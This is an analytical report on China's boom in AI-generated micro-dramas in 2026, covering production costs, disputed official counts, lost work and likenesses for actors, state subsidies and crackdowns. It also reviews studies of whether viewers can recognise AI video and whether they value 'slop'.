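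Smaller teams work in a similar order. Li Nan, who makes animated dramas with one partner, told Xinhua that they begin with an outline and detailed storyboards (*One keystroke, a new career*, 2026). They then use AI tools to produce matching frames, turn them into video, add voices and edit the episodes.

Some makers can skip the technical language too. A Yan, an office worker whose series about the Monkey King and other mythical heroes won him a million followers, struggled for two months to write prompts himself. He then switched to a program that works out the camera directions for scenes he asks for, such as hundreds of swords attacking monsters, according to Beijing Review's *The rise of AI-generated micro-dramas* (2026).

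### What AI saves

Yun reports that AI comic dramas can cost as little as 500 yuan per minute, which would be 50,000 yuan for 100 minutes. The live-action figures below come from Li, the AI production time from Caixin, and the AI team size from Qidian.

| | Live action, 2025 | Live action, July 2026 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of about 100 minutes | 300,000 yuan | 200,000 yuan | 50,000 yuan |
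| Time | 7 to 8 days of filming | 3 days of filming | Under 5 days in total |
| People | About 40 | About 30 | 4 to 7 |

The live-action figures cover only filming, so they understate the time AI saves. A whole live-action project takes 15 to 30 days, according to Caixin. Qidian had hired just over 50 people within a month of opening. If it was still about that size in June, each of its dramas took around 11 person-days of work. A live-action crew of 40 filming for seven or eight days uses about 300 person-days, excluding editing.

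Generated footage accounts for much of the cost of an AI drama. At 1 yuan per second, 100 minutes would cost 6,000 yuan if every shot worked the first time. If each shot takes three to five attempts, as Huang's do, the cost rises to between 18,000 and 30,000 yuan. A model that needed fewer attempts would save money even at the same price per second.

Caixin, Yun and Xinhua all put the cost of AI drama at about a tenth of live action. That is too low for the kind of drama Li makes, because 50,000 yuan is a sixth of her 2025 budget and a quarter of her current one. A tenth may be right for more expensive productions, and the saving can be larger for fantasy and science fiction. One person made *Guixu*, a science-fiction serial of twelve eight-minute episodes, for about 200,000 yuan. Xinhua reports that a comparable live-action production could cost up to 100 times as much.

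AI saves no money on some stories. Zhoutu can film a family quarrel in a village with real actors for less than 50,000 yuan, so it now concentrates on such dramas. Its founder, Wang Huan, told Sixth Tone that AI's advantage lies in "making two immortals arguing in the sky".

Live-action crews have also started using AI for effects. In one of Li's dramas, the hero falls from the clouds, which would have required wires and at least half a day of filming in 2025. The actor lay face down on a stone table in front of a small green screen, and AI generated the sky. The shot took less than 30 minutes, and she estimates it saved about 10,000 yuan.

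### How many AI dramas are there?

The China Netcasting Services Association, a trade association, has published quarterly counts of short dramas, and the National Radio and Television Administration, the regulator, has published running totals for 2026. Caixin's *2026年已上线55万部微短剧 超94%为AI制作* (2026) includes figures from both. China National Radio's *今年前8个月上线微短剧43万部 是去年全年的13倍* (2026) reports the regulator's eight-month total.

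| Count | New titles | AI | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association, January to March | 128,000 | 122,000 (95%) | 6,000 |
| Association, April to June | 239,000 | 153,000 (64%) | 86,000 |
| Regulator, January to August | 430,000 | Over 90% | Under 43,000 |
| Regulator, January to October | Nearly 550,000 | Over 94% | Under 33,000 |

The totals could all be correct, but only if monthly releases fell by about 60% in the summer and then nearly doubled, which would be odd. The association's figures for the two quarters add up to 367,000 titles, which leaves 63,000 for July and August combined and about 60,000 each for September and October.

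The figures for the split between AI and live action can't be reconciled in the same way. The association counted 92,000 titles without AI in the first half of the year, but the regulator's figures imply fewer than 33,000 in ten months. Even if every drama released after June was AI-generated, the AI share for the ten months would be at most 83% by the association's figures.

The two bodies must be classifying or counting dramas differently, and neither has explained how. One may classify dramas like Li's, with real actors and an AI-generated sky, as AI, while the other classifies them as live action. The association's second-quarter figure may also include re-uploads of old live-action dramas.

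Crews probably did not film 86,000 new dramas in three months. That would be more than two and a half times the number of dramas of all kinds that the regulator counted in all of 2025, and it would take over 140 companies working at Zhoutu's peak rate. The association's figures also don't quite agree with each other. Jinyang's *微短剧二季度成绩单* (2026) reports that the association's second-quarter guide puts live action at about a tenth of first-quarter releases, but the association's count for that quarter implies less than 5%. The regulator's split therefore seems more plausible for newly filmed dramas.

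The regulator's comparison with the previous year is less convincing. It says the 550,000 titles are nearly 17 times the 2025 total of 33,000. But DataEye, a company that tracks the industry, found about 180,000 AI dramas on Douyin alone at the end of March, according to Huxiu's *AI短剧的下一个风口，是孵化原生AI演员？* (2026). If 122,000 of those had appeared since January, at least 58,000 were older, which is more than the official total for 2025. Either DataEye counts videos that the official bodies leave out, or the 2025 total missed many AI dramas and the real increase was much smaller than 17-fold.

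Most of these titles also differ from the dramas that Hongguo used to commission. Hongguo releases more than 1,000 new dramas a month, Yun reports, while the regulator's total works out to about 55,000 a month nationwide. Douyin, where people can upload dramas themselves, had 221,900 new ones in the first half of 2026, or about 60% of the association's total for that period. A title in these counts can be a hundred-minute serial from a studio or a few episodes that someone made at home.

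## Who gains and loses from China's AI dramas, and are they slop?

Very few AI dramas make a profit. Xinhua reports that only 1.3% reach 50 million views, the point at which DataEye considers an AI drama to break even. Huang Qiang, a vice-president of the technology company Kunlun Tech, said that about 2,450 of the 490,000 micro-dramas released between January and September 2026, or 0.5%, became hits, according to People's Daily's *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (2026).

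The figures probably differ because Huang has a higher standard for success, although he did not define a hit. According to Kocpc, a Taiwanese technology site, 0.47% of the 221,900 AI dramas that appeared on Douyin in the first half of 2026 passed 100 million views, which is close to Huang's share. Live-action dramas make up less than a tenth of his total, so including them can't explain much of the gap.

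A view count is only a rough guide to profit. If every episode counts separately, a 100-episode drama reaches 50 million views once 500,000 people have watched it to the end. Costs also vary, and *Guixu*, the one-person science-fiction serial, passed 100 million views but cost about 200,000 yuan. If 50 million views just cover the cost of a 20,000-yuan drama, 100 million views would bring in 40,000 yuan at the same rate, so a drama as popular and expensive as *Guixu* could lose four-fifths of its budget.

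Kocpc reports that earnings per 10,000 views have fallen by 90%. If so, a drama that once broke even at 50 million views would now need 500 million.

### What one success has to pay for

Suppose a studio spends 20,000 yuan on each drama, 1.3% of its dramas succeed and the rest earn nothing. The studio makes about 77 dramas for every success, so each success must cover the cost of all 77. Using the same formula as for AI clips, c ÷ p, each success must bring in at least 20,000 ÷ 0.013, or about 1.5 million yuan, for the studio to break even. If each drama costs 50,000 yuan, that rises to about 3.8 million.

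A drama that just reaches DataEye's line earns back its own cost of 20,000 yuan, but nothing towards the cost of the other 76. If income rises in step with views, earning 1.5 million yuan would take nearly four billion views. The number of views needed is actually lower, because failures usually earn something. For example, a drama with 25 million views would recover half its cost.

Success may not last long either. *AI Short Drama Boom Could End in Losses for 99% of Newcomers* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a producer who says that copying a live-action drama takes at least half a month, while copying an AI drama takes a day or two. An AI drama's audience usually peaks for only one or two weeks, so a copy can appear while the original is still earning. The 99% in the title is an estimate that industry insiders gave the reporters for companies with no experience. It seems to be more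 a warning than a measurement, since even at average odds a company that made 77 dramas would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

Companies that sell computing power get paid for the failures as well. Xinhua reports that the maker of *Guixu* spent about 2,000 yuan on computing per finished minute. That comes to about 192,000 yuan for the 96-minute serial, nearly the whole budget. Kuaishou's video generator Kling had revenue of more than 650 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026, though many of its customers don't make dramas.

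Platforms are also well protected from losses. Studios pay to make the AI dramas and have to guess which will succeed. Hongguo can offer its users 77 of them and earn from any that succeed, while the failures cost it little beyond storage and checking.

### Actors, crews and studio towns

Much of the money AI saves producers used to go to workers. In *China's Studios Feel the Pinch as Mini-Drama Producers Pivot to AI* (Ma, 2026), the head of a company in Xi'an says that an 80-episode series used to cost more than 400,000 yuan, including over 300,000 for actors, and that he can make one with AI for just over 100,000.

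Nobody seems to have counted the jobs lost in 2026. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues at Peking University estimated that in 2025 micro-dramas employed about 690,000 people directly and supported another 1.34 million jobs indirectly. They put the direct work at 36.85 million days, or about 53 days per person, so most of these people must have worked on dramas for only part of the year. They can lose bookings without being dismissed, so they are unlikely to appear in any count of redundancies.

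The OECD's *AI-Generated Short Dramas Cause Addiction and Job Loss in China* (2026) mentions a 75% drop in live-action filming, but it is an entry in a database of AI incidents, and its summary is AI-generated. Live-action releases also partly recovered in the spring.

Pay figures are more informative. *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters* (Chen, 2026) cites a report by the state broadcaster CCTV that by July, pay had fallen by more than half for leading actors and by more than 80% on average for mid-tier actors, while extras were getting less than 100 yuan a day. People in Zhengzhou gave Sixth Tone similar accounts. Luo Haoyu, an actor who had worked up to 28 days a month, got 20 days of work in the three months after the Spring Festival, and his monthly income fell from around 20,000 yuan to roughly 5,000. A 22-year-old extra had found one job in ten days,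 which paid 110 yuan.

Zhoutu, a Zhengzhou company, has sold the three luxury cars it bought as props and cut its staff from more than 500 to about 200. It now has a 50-person AI studio and offered many of its directors work on AI dramas for about 30% less pay. Li Jun knew roughly ten directors who received this offer, and eight accepted. Li refused because she prefers working with actors and cameras. Studio owners have also lost income. Ma reports that a filming base in Xi'an was offering discounts of about 40% to clients who signed for a year.

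The work that disappeared was often dangerous. Li remembers ambulances coming to her sets three times in one afternoon in the summer of 2025, for heatstroke, exhaustion and inflammation of the heart. She urged actors to carry heart medication. Some people may be healthier now that they work shorter hours, but losing three-quarters of one's income is a severe hardship.

AI is not the only cause. In *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions*, Jiang (2026) reports that Yin Jiaxuan, an actor who now does more live work at tourist attractions, also blames falling investment and changes in platform policy. Hongguo's withdrawal of its guarantees supports his view.

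### Borrowed faces

Some actors have also lost control of their faces and voices. gen-ai.news' *AI-generated videos are already displacing actors and livestreamers across China's entertainment industry* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report in which actors say they had to hand over voice recordings and detailed data on their appearance to keep working, but lost their jobs anyway.

Others never dealt with the studio. A stylist who specialises in traditional Hanfu clothing accused the makers of an AI costume drama, *The Peach Blossom Hairpin*, of using her photos to create an overweight, vulgar villain. A model then made similar allegations. Jiemian's *After a flood of AI-generated dramas* reports that Hongguo removed the series because the producer could not show that it had permission to use the source material, and suspended the studio for 15 days. The platform says it has since reviewed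 about 15,000 AI productions and acted against hundreds. The suspension is a mild penalty for a studio that can make a drama in under a week, since it could use the 15 days to prepare the next few.

Chinese rules require explicit consent before anyone uses a person's face or voice in AI content, Xinhua reports. The rules are harder to enforce when the victim isn't famous, because an extra whose features are used for a background character may never find out. Stars have more help. OECD's *AI-Generated Short Dramas Spark Copyright and Portrait Rights Violations in China* reports that the actress Zhao Lusi's studio threatened legal action over AI deepfakes.

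Licensing might help, and Yin says he would consider it, but famous people have more to sell. *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China's screen industry* (Li and Li, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese actress Joey Wong is among the celebrities who have permitted AI versions of their younger selves. A studio that can cast a young Joey Wong has less need for an unknown actress of the same age.

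### *Armed into the Song Dynasty*

Six people with no film training made one of the most popular AI dramas of 2026. *Armed into the Song Dynasty* follows five modern soldiers who end up in twelfth-century China shortly before invaders overthrow the Northern Song dynasty. They settle in a village and use their knowledge of engineering, medicine and tactics to protect it. The series began on 21 August and had about 1,000 episodes by early November.

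Its producers say it had 12 billion views by then, or about 12 million per episode, according to Sina's *6人兼职打造AI短剧全网播放120亿持械入宋制作团队都是兼职* (2026). The figure of four billion in other reports dates from 8 October, according to yam News' *AI短劇殺出40億播放量《持械入宋》草根30人團隊打造北宋戰爭大戲* (2026). Views would have had to triple in a month, which is possible for a series that was spreading by word of mouth, but no outside body has confirmed the larger number. In another sign of its popularity, about six million Hongguo users have registered to watch the twelfth season, according to *AI dramas, delivery rider's poetry, star-free hit film* (Zhang, 2026).

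The six makers of a hit AI drama describe their work in Yangtse Evening Post's *个体户、宝妈、网约车司机……6个普通人是如何做出爆款AI短剧《持械入宋》的？* (2026). Zhang Hansheng, the 54-year-old producer, wanted to make a drama but couldn't, so he found a full set of online courses for 1,000 yuan. Many of the team's fellow students gave up. The six live in different parts of China and build each episode from a shared library of characters, places and props. One of them, who delivers goods by van, contributed the series' most admired shot, which follows an ordinary soldier into battle. They give a shot with no visible mistakes only 60 out of 100, and may spend a day or two on an important episode.

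To make a living, their group of about 30 people used to turn out as many as 20 "assembly-line dramas" a month. It now makes fewer than ten. He Xiushan, the director, said they had underestimated how readily viewers would accept complex, serious stories. Zhang Hansheng would not disclose the series' earnings, but called online claims of more than ten million yuan exaggerated.

Young film-makers have benefited too. Three people born after 2000 made *The Inverse Zone*, a mystery about monsters, for about 4,000 to 5,000 yuan per ordinary episode. They prepared for nearly two months. Each of the first three episodes got more than a million likes on Douyin. Hu Hai, one of the three, told Li and Li that a small team could not have afforded to film it.

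### Are they slop?

Most AI dramas get far less care. TechNode describes platforms full of interchangeable AI faces and recycled storylines. Xinhua lists faces that change between shots, shifting backgrounds and gaps in the plot. Zhu Wei, a law professor in Beijing, calls such mass-produced dramas "digital slop" in Global Times' *China's new regulation keeps micro-drama boom going, not fizzling out* (2026).

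*Armed into the Song Dynasty* is made in bulk, which is one condition in the definition of AI slop, but it isn't low-effort or poor quality. Its makers can produce 100 episodes a week, but they work hard on them, and most viewers seem to like the result. If those viewers are right about its quality, it doesn't meet Merriam-Webster's definition either. It doesn't meet Macquarie's because six million people have asked for more.

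The series fits the description by Kommers and colleagues better. Six people produced battles that would otherwise have needed huge crowds of extras, which is asymmetric effort, and the format suits mass production. Whether its competence is superficial is a matter of taste.

A drama copied from a hit in two days, with a stock face and a borrowed plot, would count as slop under nearly any of these definitions if viewers noticed and minded. But the 98.7% of AI dramas that lose money are not all slop. Some may be good dramas that the algorithm never showed to enough people.

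Viewers can also enjoy a drama and think poorly of it. Oksana, a 26-year-old actress, has lost most of her work to AI dramas but is "obsessed" with them. She told ABC News that they were "truly good", and that she falls asleep listening to them and can't focus on anything else. She also called AI "formulaic" and said it gets tiresome, according to ChinaTechNews' repost of the interview, *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026). Her viewing would look like enthusiasm in a platform's data, but it is hard to tell from her own account whether she was watching slop.

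### Subsidies and crackdowns

The Chinese state helps pay for AI dramas while trying to get rid of many of them. The current five-year plan lists micro-dramas as an emerging cultural industry. People's Daily reports that a development area in Beijing supplies creators with computing power through a "token factory" and gives small studios vouchers for it. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai to support quality development of AI-powered micro dramas* (2026) announced similar help in May. Companies there can get support for renting computing power and using outside AI models, up to 3 million yuan for an outstanding drama, and up to 10 million yuan for developing AI agents that help make dramas. A local government in Hebei province gives the makers of *Armed into the Song Dynasty* free premises.

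A prize for an outstanding drama rewards quality, but a voucher makes every drama cheaper to produce, including the bad ones. If vouchers cut the cost in the earlier example from 20,000 to 15,000 yuan, each success would need to bring in only about 1.15 million yuan, so studios could afford more failures.

Restrictions have also grown. In June, the National Radio and Television Administration began a two-month campaign against violent, sexual and "wealth-flaunting" dramas, according to *‘Distorted views’* (Li, 2026). Its first full set of rules for micro-dramas took effect on 1 September. The rules cover dramas with episodes of under 20 minutes and ban 11 kinds of content, such as distortions of the nation's history. Makers who use AI must put a visible notice in every episode, according to *《微短剧发展管理办法》9月1日起施行* (Bai, 2026). TechNode adds that platforms may not use recommendation algorithms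 designed to encourage excessive or addictive viewing.

The rules divide dramas into three classes by budget and subject. According to the text in Beijing News' *《微短剧发展管理办法》公布 9月1日起施行* (2026), the top class covers expensive dramas and those about sensitive subjects such as politics, the military or religion. Their makers must register before production. The regulator sets the spending limits separately. Sixth Tone's *China’s Ultrashort Dramas Must Now Clear Official Review* gives the limits in an earlier version of the system as 300,000 and 1 million yuan. If the new limits are similar, nearly every AI drama on an ordinary subject will be in the lowest class, however many people watch it. Budget was a better guide when reaching a large audience cost a lot of money.

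In November, the regulator began another two-month campaign, this time against shoddy, vulgar and formulaic dramas, and on 1 December it announced eight measures. Individuals will have to upload dramas through a special channel, and a person must check each one before release, according to Sixth Tone's *China Tightens Short Drama Rules, Removing Thousands of Videos* (2026). This may be more practical than it sounds, because about 520 full-time reviewers could watch all of the roughly 55,000 dramas released in a month, even if each lasted 100 minutes.

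Platforms must also stop paying people to watch dramas by the end of 2026 and remind them more often to take breaks, according to Xinhua's *China to step up regulation on micro-dramas with vulgar, harmful content* (2026). The media scholar Oscar Zhou told the Guardian that this is an important change, because the state is now regulating how platforms make money from screen time as well as what the dramas contain (quoted in Landymore, *China Declares War on AI Slop, Deletes a Year’s Worth of Microdramas*, 2026).

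The regulator says that in 2026 it and provincial authorities have removed 195,000 harmful or vulgar dramas, 280,000 formulaic works and 42,000 items that used stolen faces or voices. The first two categories total 475,000, nearly as many as the 490,000 dramas released in the first nine months. But the removals may include older titles and several copies of the same work, so these figures don't mean that almost all new dramas were removed.

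Landymore's title calls this a war on AI slop, which is only partly right, because the rules also target particular themes. *China tightens micro-drama oversight, targeting vulgar content and addictive viewing* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) reports that platforms must greatly reduce the share of dramas about domineering chief executives, rebirth, sweet romance, comebacks and time travel, and that their algorithms must not favour them. This could hurt a carefully filmed romance about a chief executive and spare a careless AI drama with an approved message. *Armed into the Song Dynasty* is itself a time-travel story. Guo Xiaowei, a Beijing lawyer, warned that a wealthy character does not prove that a drama promotes materialism, and said that anyone removing a drama should identify the scenes and rules concerned. Two days after the announcement, users were complaining that dramas they were halfway through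 had vanished from Hongguo.

### Selling dramas abroad

The September rules encourage exports, and foreign viewers are becoming a source of income. TechNode reports that TikTok's revenue-sharing payments for short dramas totaled more than $110 million between January and July 2026, including over $29 million in July. July's payments were about twice the monthly average for the previous six months. These figures cover all short dramas, so the AI share could be much smaller. Even at July's rate, TikTok would pay out about $350 million a year, while DataEye forecasts that AI dramas in China will be worth 40 billion yuan (about $6 billion) in 2026. The two figures are only loosely comparable because TikTok's covers only what it pays out.

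AI makes dramas easier to adapt for foreign viewers as well as to produce. Hao Cheng of the video service Mango TV told Xinhua that AI can replace costumes, settings and internet references while keeping the plot, so companies have less need for separate local teams.

Finding those viewers is still expensive. Lv and colleagues report that COL Group, a Chinese digital publisher, increased its revenue by 43% in 2025 but made a loss. Its sales expenses doubled, mainly because it was advertising short dramas overseas. iReader Technology went from profit to loss that year as it spent more on marketing and production. Both results predate Seedance 2.0, which has since cut the cost of making dramas but not of advertising them.

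## Do audiences want it, and can they recognise it?

Nearly half of American consumers in a 2026 survey agreed that generative AI had made content worse, yet YouTube channels that post only slop have drawn billions of views. Viewers may not realise that a video is AI-generated, or may watch it without thinking it worth their time. The people who watch may also differ from the people who complain, and bots may account for some of the views.

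These explanations can all be partly true, but the remedy depends on which matters most. Better labels could shrink slop's audience if it mainly fools people. But if some people enjoy slop and different people object to it, removing it would please the critics and deprive the fans of something they like.

### What people tell pollsters

Gartner (2026), a research company that advises marketers, surveyed 307 US consumers in March 2026, and 49% agreed that generative AI had made the quality of available content worse. Even if this were a random sample, the margin of error would be 5.6 percentage points, giving a range of about 43% to 55%. Gartner's announcement doesn't report how many of the other 51% disagreed and how many had no opinion, so critics could far outnumber the people who disagree with them, or the two groups could be about the same size. The statement also covered content of every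 kind, so someone could agree with it because of bad search results and still enjoy AI-generated videos on social media.

In a larger survey of 1,539 US consumers in October 2025, Gartner (2026) found that half would prefer to do business with brands that avoid generative AI in advertising and other consumer-facing content. Respondents could state this preference without having to act on it, and people may expect more of a company with an advertising budget than of a stranger posting on social media.

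Younger people were more critical in the March survey. Among a group that included Gen Z and millennials, 57% thought AI had made content worse. Gartner doesn't give the group sizes, but if this group made up half the sample, the figure for everyone else would be about 41%. The 16-point difference would then have a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is probably real. Younger people may see more slop or be better at spotting it.

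Chinese viewers seem to mind slop less, but the evidence is thin. Dao Insights' *Why don't Chinese netizens care about "AI slop"?* (2025) describes reactions on the social media app Rednote to AI videos of an orange cat eating other animals. Most commenters discussed the story seriously or asked how someone had made it. The article suggests that Chinese users care less about copyright in the material used to train models, and that strict regulation removes AI-made fake news before it spreads far. These are one commentator's impressions from mid-2025 and aren't based on a survey. Shi and colleagues' viewing data suggest otherwise, since users of a Chinese platform were less likely to keep watching an AI video than a similar one made without AI.

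### Can people tell AI video from real video?

People can watch a video of a cat with human fingers knowing that it is artificial. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026) reports on a meeting of specialists at Columbia University and describes a distinction made by Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator. *Expressive* slop is openly artificial, and most of its audience knows it. *Deceptive* slop gives no sign that it is synthetic and can pass for real when people scroll quickly. Failure to recognise AI can therefore explain only the popularity of deceptive slop.

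Three recent experiments tested whether people could recognise realistic AI-generated clips. In the largest, *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 American adults recruited in November 2025 each watched 18 silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them real and half made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. They judged 62.5% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. According to Xue and colleagues, people also did only slightly better than chance in earlier studies of images and video.

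Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 clips of film scenes, historical footage and natural environments. Their overall accuracy was 60%, but they recognised only 43% of the clips Veo 3 had generated from text alone as AI-generated, compared with 79% of the clips another model had animated from a still image. Because each technique used a different model, the experiment can't show whether the technique or the model made the difference.

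Mistakes could matter most with crisis footage. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, asked 20 reviewers to judge whether clips of events such as wars and disasters were real. Nine generators made the AI clips, starting each one from the first frame of a real video. The reviewers recognised 60.3% of AI clips overall but only 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0, the model behind many of China's AI dramas. Of the roughly 16,000 AI clips, 633 fooled five reviewers in turn.

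A figure of 43% or 41% depends partly on how readily people call any video AI, so it doesn't show on its own that they do worse than a coin toss. Someone who trusts every video will miss every AI clip but never mislabel a real one. A fairer measure is the share of AI clips that people call AI minus the share of real clips that they call AI. A result of zero would mean that they can't tell the difference.

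| Scenes | Generator | AI clips called AI | Real clips called AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life | Sora 2, Veo 3, Midjourney | 62% | 37% | 25 points |
| Film, history, nature | Veo 3, from text | 43% | 36% | 7 points |
| Film, history, nature | LTX Video, from an image | 79% | 36% | 43 points |
| Crises | Seedance 2.0 | 41% | 23% | 18 points |
| Crises | Kling | 45% | 23% | 22 points |
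| Crises | OmniWeaving | 76% | 23% | 53 points |

By this measure, Liang and colleagues' reviewers did better on Seedance clips than Sarfraz and colleagues' participants did on Veo 3 clips, even though they recognised a slightly smaller share. The averages in the table also imply that Sarfraz and colleagues' participants called about 46% of the clips AI, although half were. This casts doubt on their conclusion that viewers tend to assume videos are synthetic.

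None of these figures measures how often people recognise slop in a feed. The researchers chose convincing clips and removed the sound, which made them harder to detect than a typical slop video with a robotic voice and a telltale account name. But they also told participants to look for AI, which people scrolling for fun have little reason to do. Liang and colleagues' reviewers also had unusual practice, since each judged more than 2,000 clips, about nine in ten of them AI-generated. Generators have improved since 2025, so the results for Sora 2 and Veo 3 probably overstate how well people would do now.

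Eye movements don't seem to reveal much either. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) tracked the gaze of 40 people and found no difference in how they looked at real and AI videos.

People also mistake real videos for AI, which makes the surveys harder to interpret. If a fifth of the videos in a feed were AI-generated and people judged them as Xue and colleagues' participants did, they would flag about 12 of the 20 AI videos in every 100, but also 29 of the 80 real ones. Seven in ten of the videos they flagged would be real. Some complaints about AI slop must therefore be about videos that people filmed, while some AI videos don't add to the complaints because viewers enjoyed them and took them for real.

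### Misplaced confidence

People are also poor judges of their own ability to spot AI. On average, Xue and colleagues' participants thought they would rank at the 63rd percentile among American adults, about 13 points above their actual average rank within the study. The least accurate quarter got 45% right and ranked at about the 13th percentile, but had placed themselves at the 59th. The most accurate quarter got 82% right and placed themselves only at the 67th. Older participants did worse than younger ones but weren't correspondingly less confident. This supports what Cunningham, who runs AI pages on Facebook, expects, which is that many older users won't notice AI content.

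Overconfident participants, those more certain than their accuracy justified, were more willing to share videos they took for real and less willing to share those they took for AI. The experiment had just asked them where each video came from, which may have made its origin seem more important than it would in a feed. Still, the result suggests that some AI videos would spread less if people recognised them as AI. Wu and colleagues also cite research in which TikTok's AI labels reduced engagement.

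### Fans, critics and bots

A small group of fans can produce most of the views of slop. Imagine 1,000 users, of whom 800 dislike slop and each watch one slop video a day before they can swipe away. The other 200 enjoy it and each watch 20 a day. The fans account for 4,000 of the 4,800 daily views, or 83%. Slop would look popular from its view counts, even though four in five users would truthfully say in a survey that they dislike it.

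Some people, however, are both fans and critics. In one Reddit post that Li and Banks collected, a user called a video of people falling from a cliffside ride their "favorite brand of AI slop" and also an "insane disaster". Oksana, the Chinese actress hooked on AI dramas, is another example. To find out how common such viewers are, researchers would have to compare people's opinions with their viewing records. *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That* (Nishal, Sax and Kieslich, 2026) calls for interviews and surveys on why people do or don't watch, which suggests that little is known about this.

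Reddit users also suspect bots. Li and Banks counted 19 mentions of suspicious engagement. One poster had found identical comments under two videos, with thousands of likes between them, and another was puzzled by rows of heart emojis under a video of kittens in mortal danger. But people post hearts too, as Garilao does when he replies to critics of his kitten clips.

Nobody has measured how much of slop's engagement is fake, but fake views would have to be extremely common for slop to have few real viewers. Even if bots produced 90% of the cat saga's 186.5 million views, nearly 19 million would be genuine.

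### Writers gain and readers lose

The experiment on 680 Americans that Shen and colleagues cite, reported in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025), tested AI tools in written discussion, not video. Participants discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income in online groups of five, spending ten minutes on each topic. Some groups had no AI, and each of the others had one of four tools: a chatbot, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas for starting a conversation.

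All four tools made comments longer. Comments averaged 29 words with the chatbot, against 19 in the groups without AI. The conversation starters also spread participation more evenly and made replies more likely. But participants in the chatbot and conversation-starter groups rated one another's comments as less informative and lower in quality, and all four tools led to more "dislike" reactions. None of the tools improved the overall experience for readers, though suggested replies attracted more "love" reactions. Møller and colleagues conclude that AI lowered the quality of later conversation, even among people who weren't using it.

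Yet participants liked having the tools. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average willingness to use them on real social media was between 3.5 and 4.0. This may be the most useful result for explaining slop, because it shows how people can want AI for their own posts and dislike it in everyone else's. Only the writer benefits from a quicker or longer post, but the drawbacks affect everyone who reads it.

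Suspicion of AI use may explain some of the low ratings. Participants in the AI groups believed about 40% of the others were using AI tools, compared with 14% in the groups without AI. The comments also weren't slop in the full sense, since only 13% to 16% of comments in the chatbot groups directly overlapped with the chatbot's text.

Readers may not mind AI when they have no reason to suspect it. For *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 3, rewrite six real posts from before 2020. The 214 participants trusted the rewritten posts about as much as the originals. When asked afterwards which posts AI had altered, they were right 49% of the time and tended to assume a human author when unsure.

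One instruction told the models to add an idea that wasn't in the original post. Readers found these posts more trustworthy and transparent, although they had no way to check the added idea. The posts all began with something a person wanted to say, so the experiment shows that readers accept AI polish, but not whether they would accept posts that didn't start from a person's idea. This acceptance may help explain why AI-assisted posts got slightly more engagement in Wu and colleagues' LinkedIn data.

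### The case for slop

Kommers and colleagues argue that slop keeps spreading, even if it has little value, because people want more content than humans can supply. Plenty of videos exist, but each person would also like some that nobody has made because too few others would watch them. Economists call the best balance between the benefits of variety and the cost of producing it "optimum product diversity", and AI shifts that balance by making each item cheaper to produce.

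AI can make a video worth producing even when few people want it. If 500 people would each value an absurd video at ten cents, it is worth $50 to them in total. Filming it for $200 would be a waste, but making it with AI for $1 would produce a net benefit of $49. Kommers and colleagues give the example of a child who would love to see a video of their own father, not anyone else's, dancing wildly in his underwear. The father refuses to do it. They also argue that people can use such material to express themselves. For example, a picture of themselves walking on the moon might capture their state of mind better than words would.

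Nishal and colleagues object that this example isn't typical of slop, because the child's video is a private joke with a clear point, whereas slop floods feeds with material that has no particular point. This is slightly unfair, because Kommers and colleagues describe slop as a family resemblance, in which no single feature is essential. But the objection does limit their argument. A video made for one child reveals little about why strangers watch many versions of the same story about a betrayed cat, and a story that popular hardly serves a neglected niche.

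They also argue that platforms manufacture much of the demand. Feeds train people to consume constantly, and slop satisfies that appetite. Manufactured demand would be hard to separate from authentic demand, since advertising and habit shape most tastes. A pleasure also isn't worthless just because a company encouraged it. One reasonable test would be whether people still want these videos after a few weeks away from the feed.

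The objection about hidden harms is stronger. Nishal and colleagues list environmental damage, the growing power of technology companies, mass political manipulation and loss of privacy. The father in the example, for instance, never agreed to appear in his underwear. The $49 gain calculated above includes only the fans and the maker. If the algorithm also shows the video to 5,000 people who would each pay a cent to avoid it, their combined loss of $50 outweighs the gain.

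For a single video, annoyance may well matter more than energy use. Coignion and colleagues estimate about 100 watt-hours per clip, which would cost two cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. That price doesn't cover all the environmental damage from the electricity, but the damage from one clip is small, and the energy argument depends on the billions of other clips.

The two sides also disagree about whether critics will come to admire slop, as they did some kitsch. Nishal and colleagues point out that if critics' past mistakes were a reason to admire slop, they would be just as good a reason to admire spam and clickbait. Kitsch gained cultural value because many people knew the same objects and discussed them for decades, which can't happen with a video made for one viewer. Fan fiction earned respect in a similar way, through communities with shared conventions and regular feedback.

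Italian Brainrot suggests that AI-generated nonsense can develop such a community too. In early 2025, TikTok users remixed a cast of characters with mock-Italian names and AI voices, including Ballerina Cappuccina, a dancer with a coffee cup for a head. Weedon and colleagues describe the trend as participatory and ironic, and partly a parody of slop. Fans chose to take part and built on the same characters. That gives the trend a better claim to cultural value than clips generated in bulk, though the two can look alike in a feed.

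### Why watch time is weak evidence of benefit

Kommers and colleagues note that content needn't be especially rewarding when it's so easy to get. Its views are therefore weak evidence of its value. If everyone who started the one-minute cat saga finished it, they spent 3.1 million hours on it, as much as 1.55 million people would spend on a two-hour film. Anyone who paid $10 to see the film must have expected at least $10 worth of enjoyment, whereas viewers of the cat saga only had to prefer watching it for a minute to scrolling on. A platform that ranks by watch time would treat the two as equally valuable.

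Watch time also doesn't measure how people feel afterwards. A platform could learn more by asking users the next day which videos they were glad to have seen.

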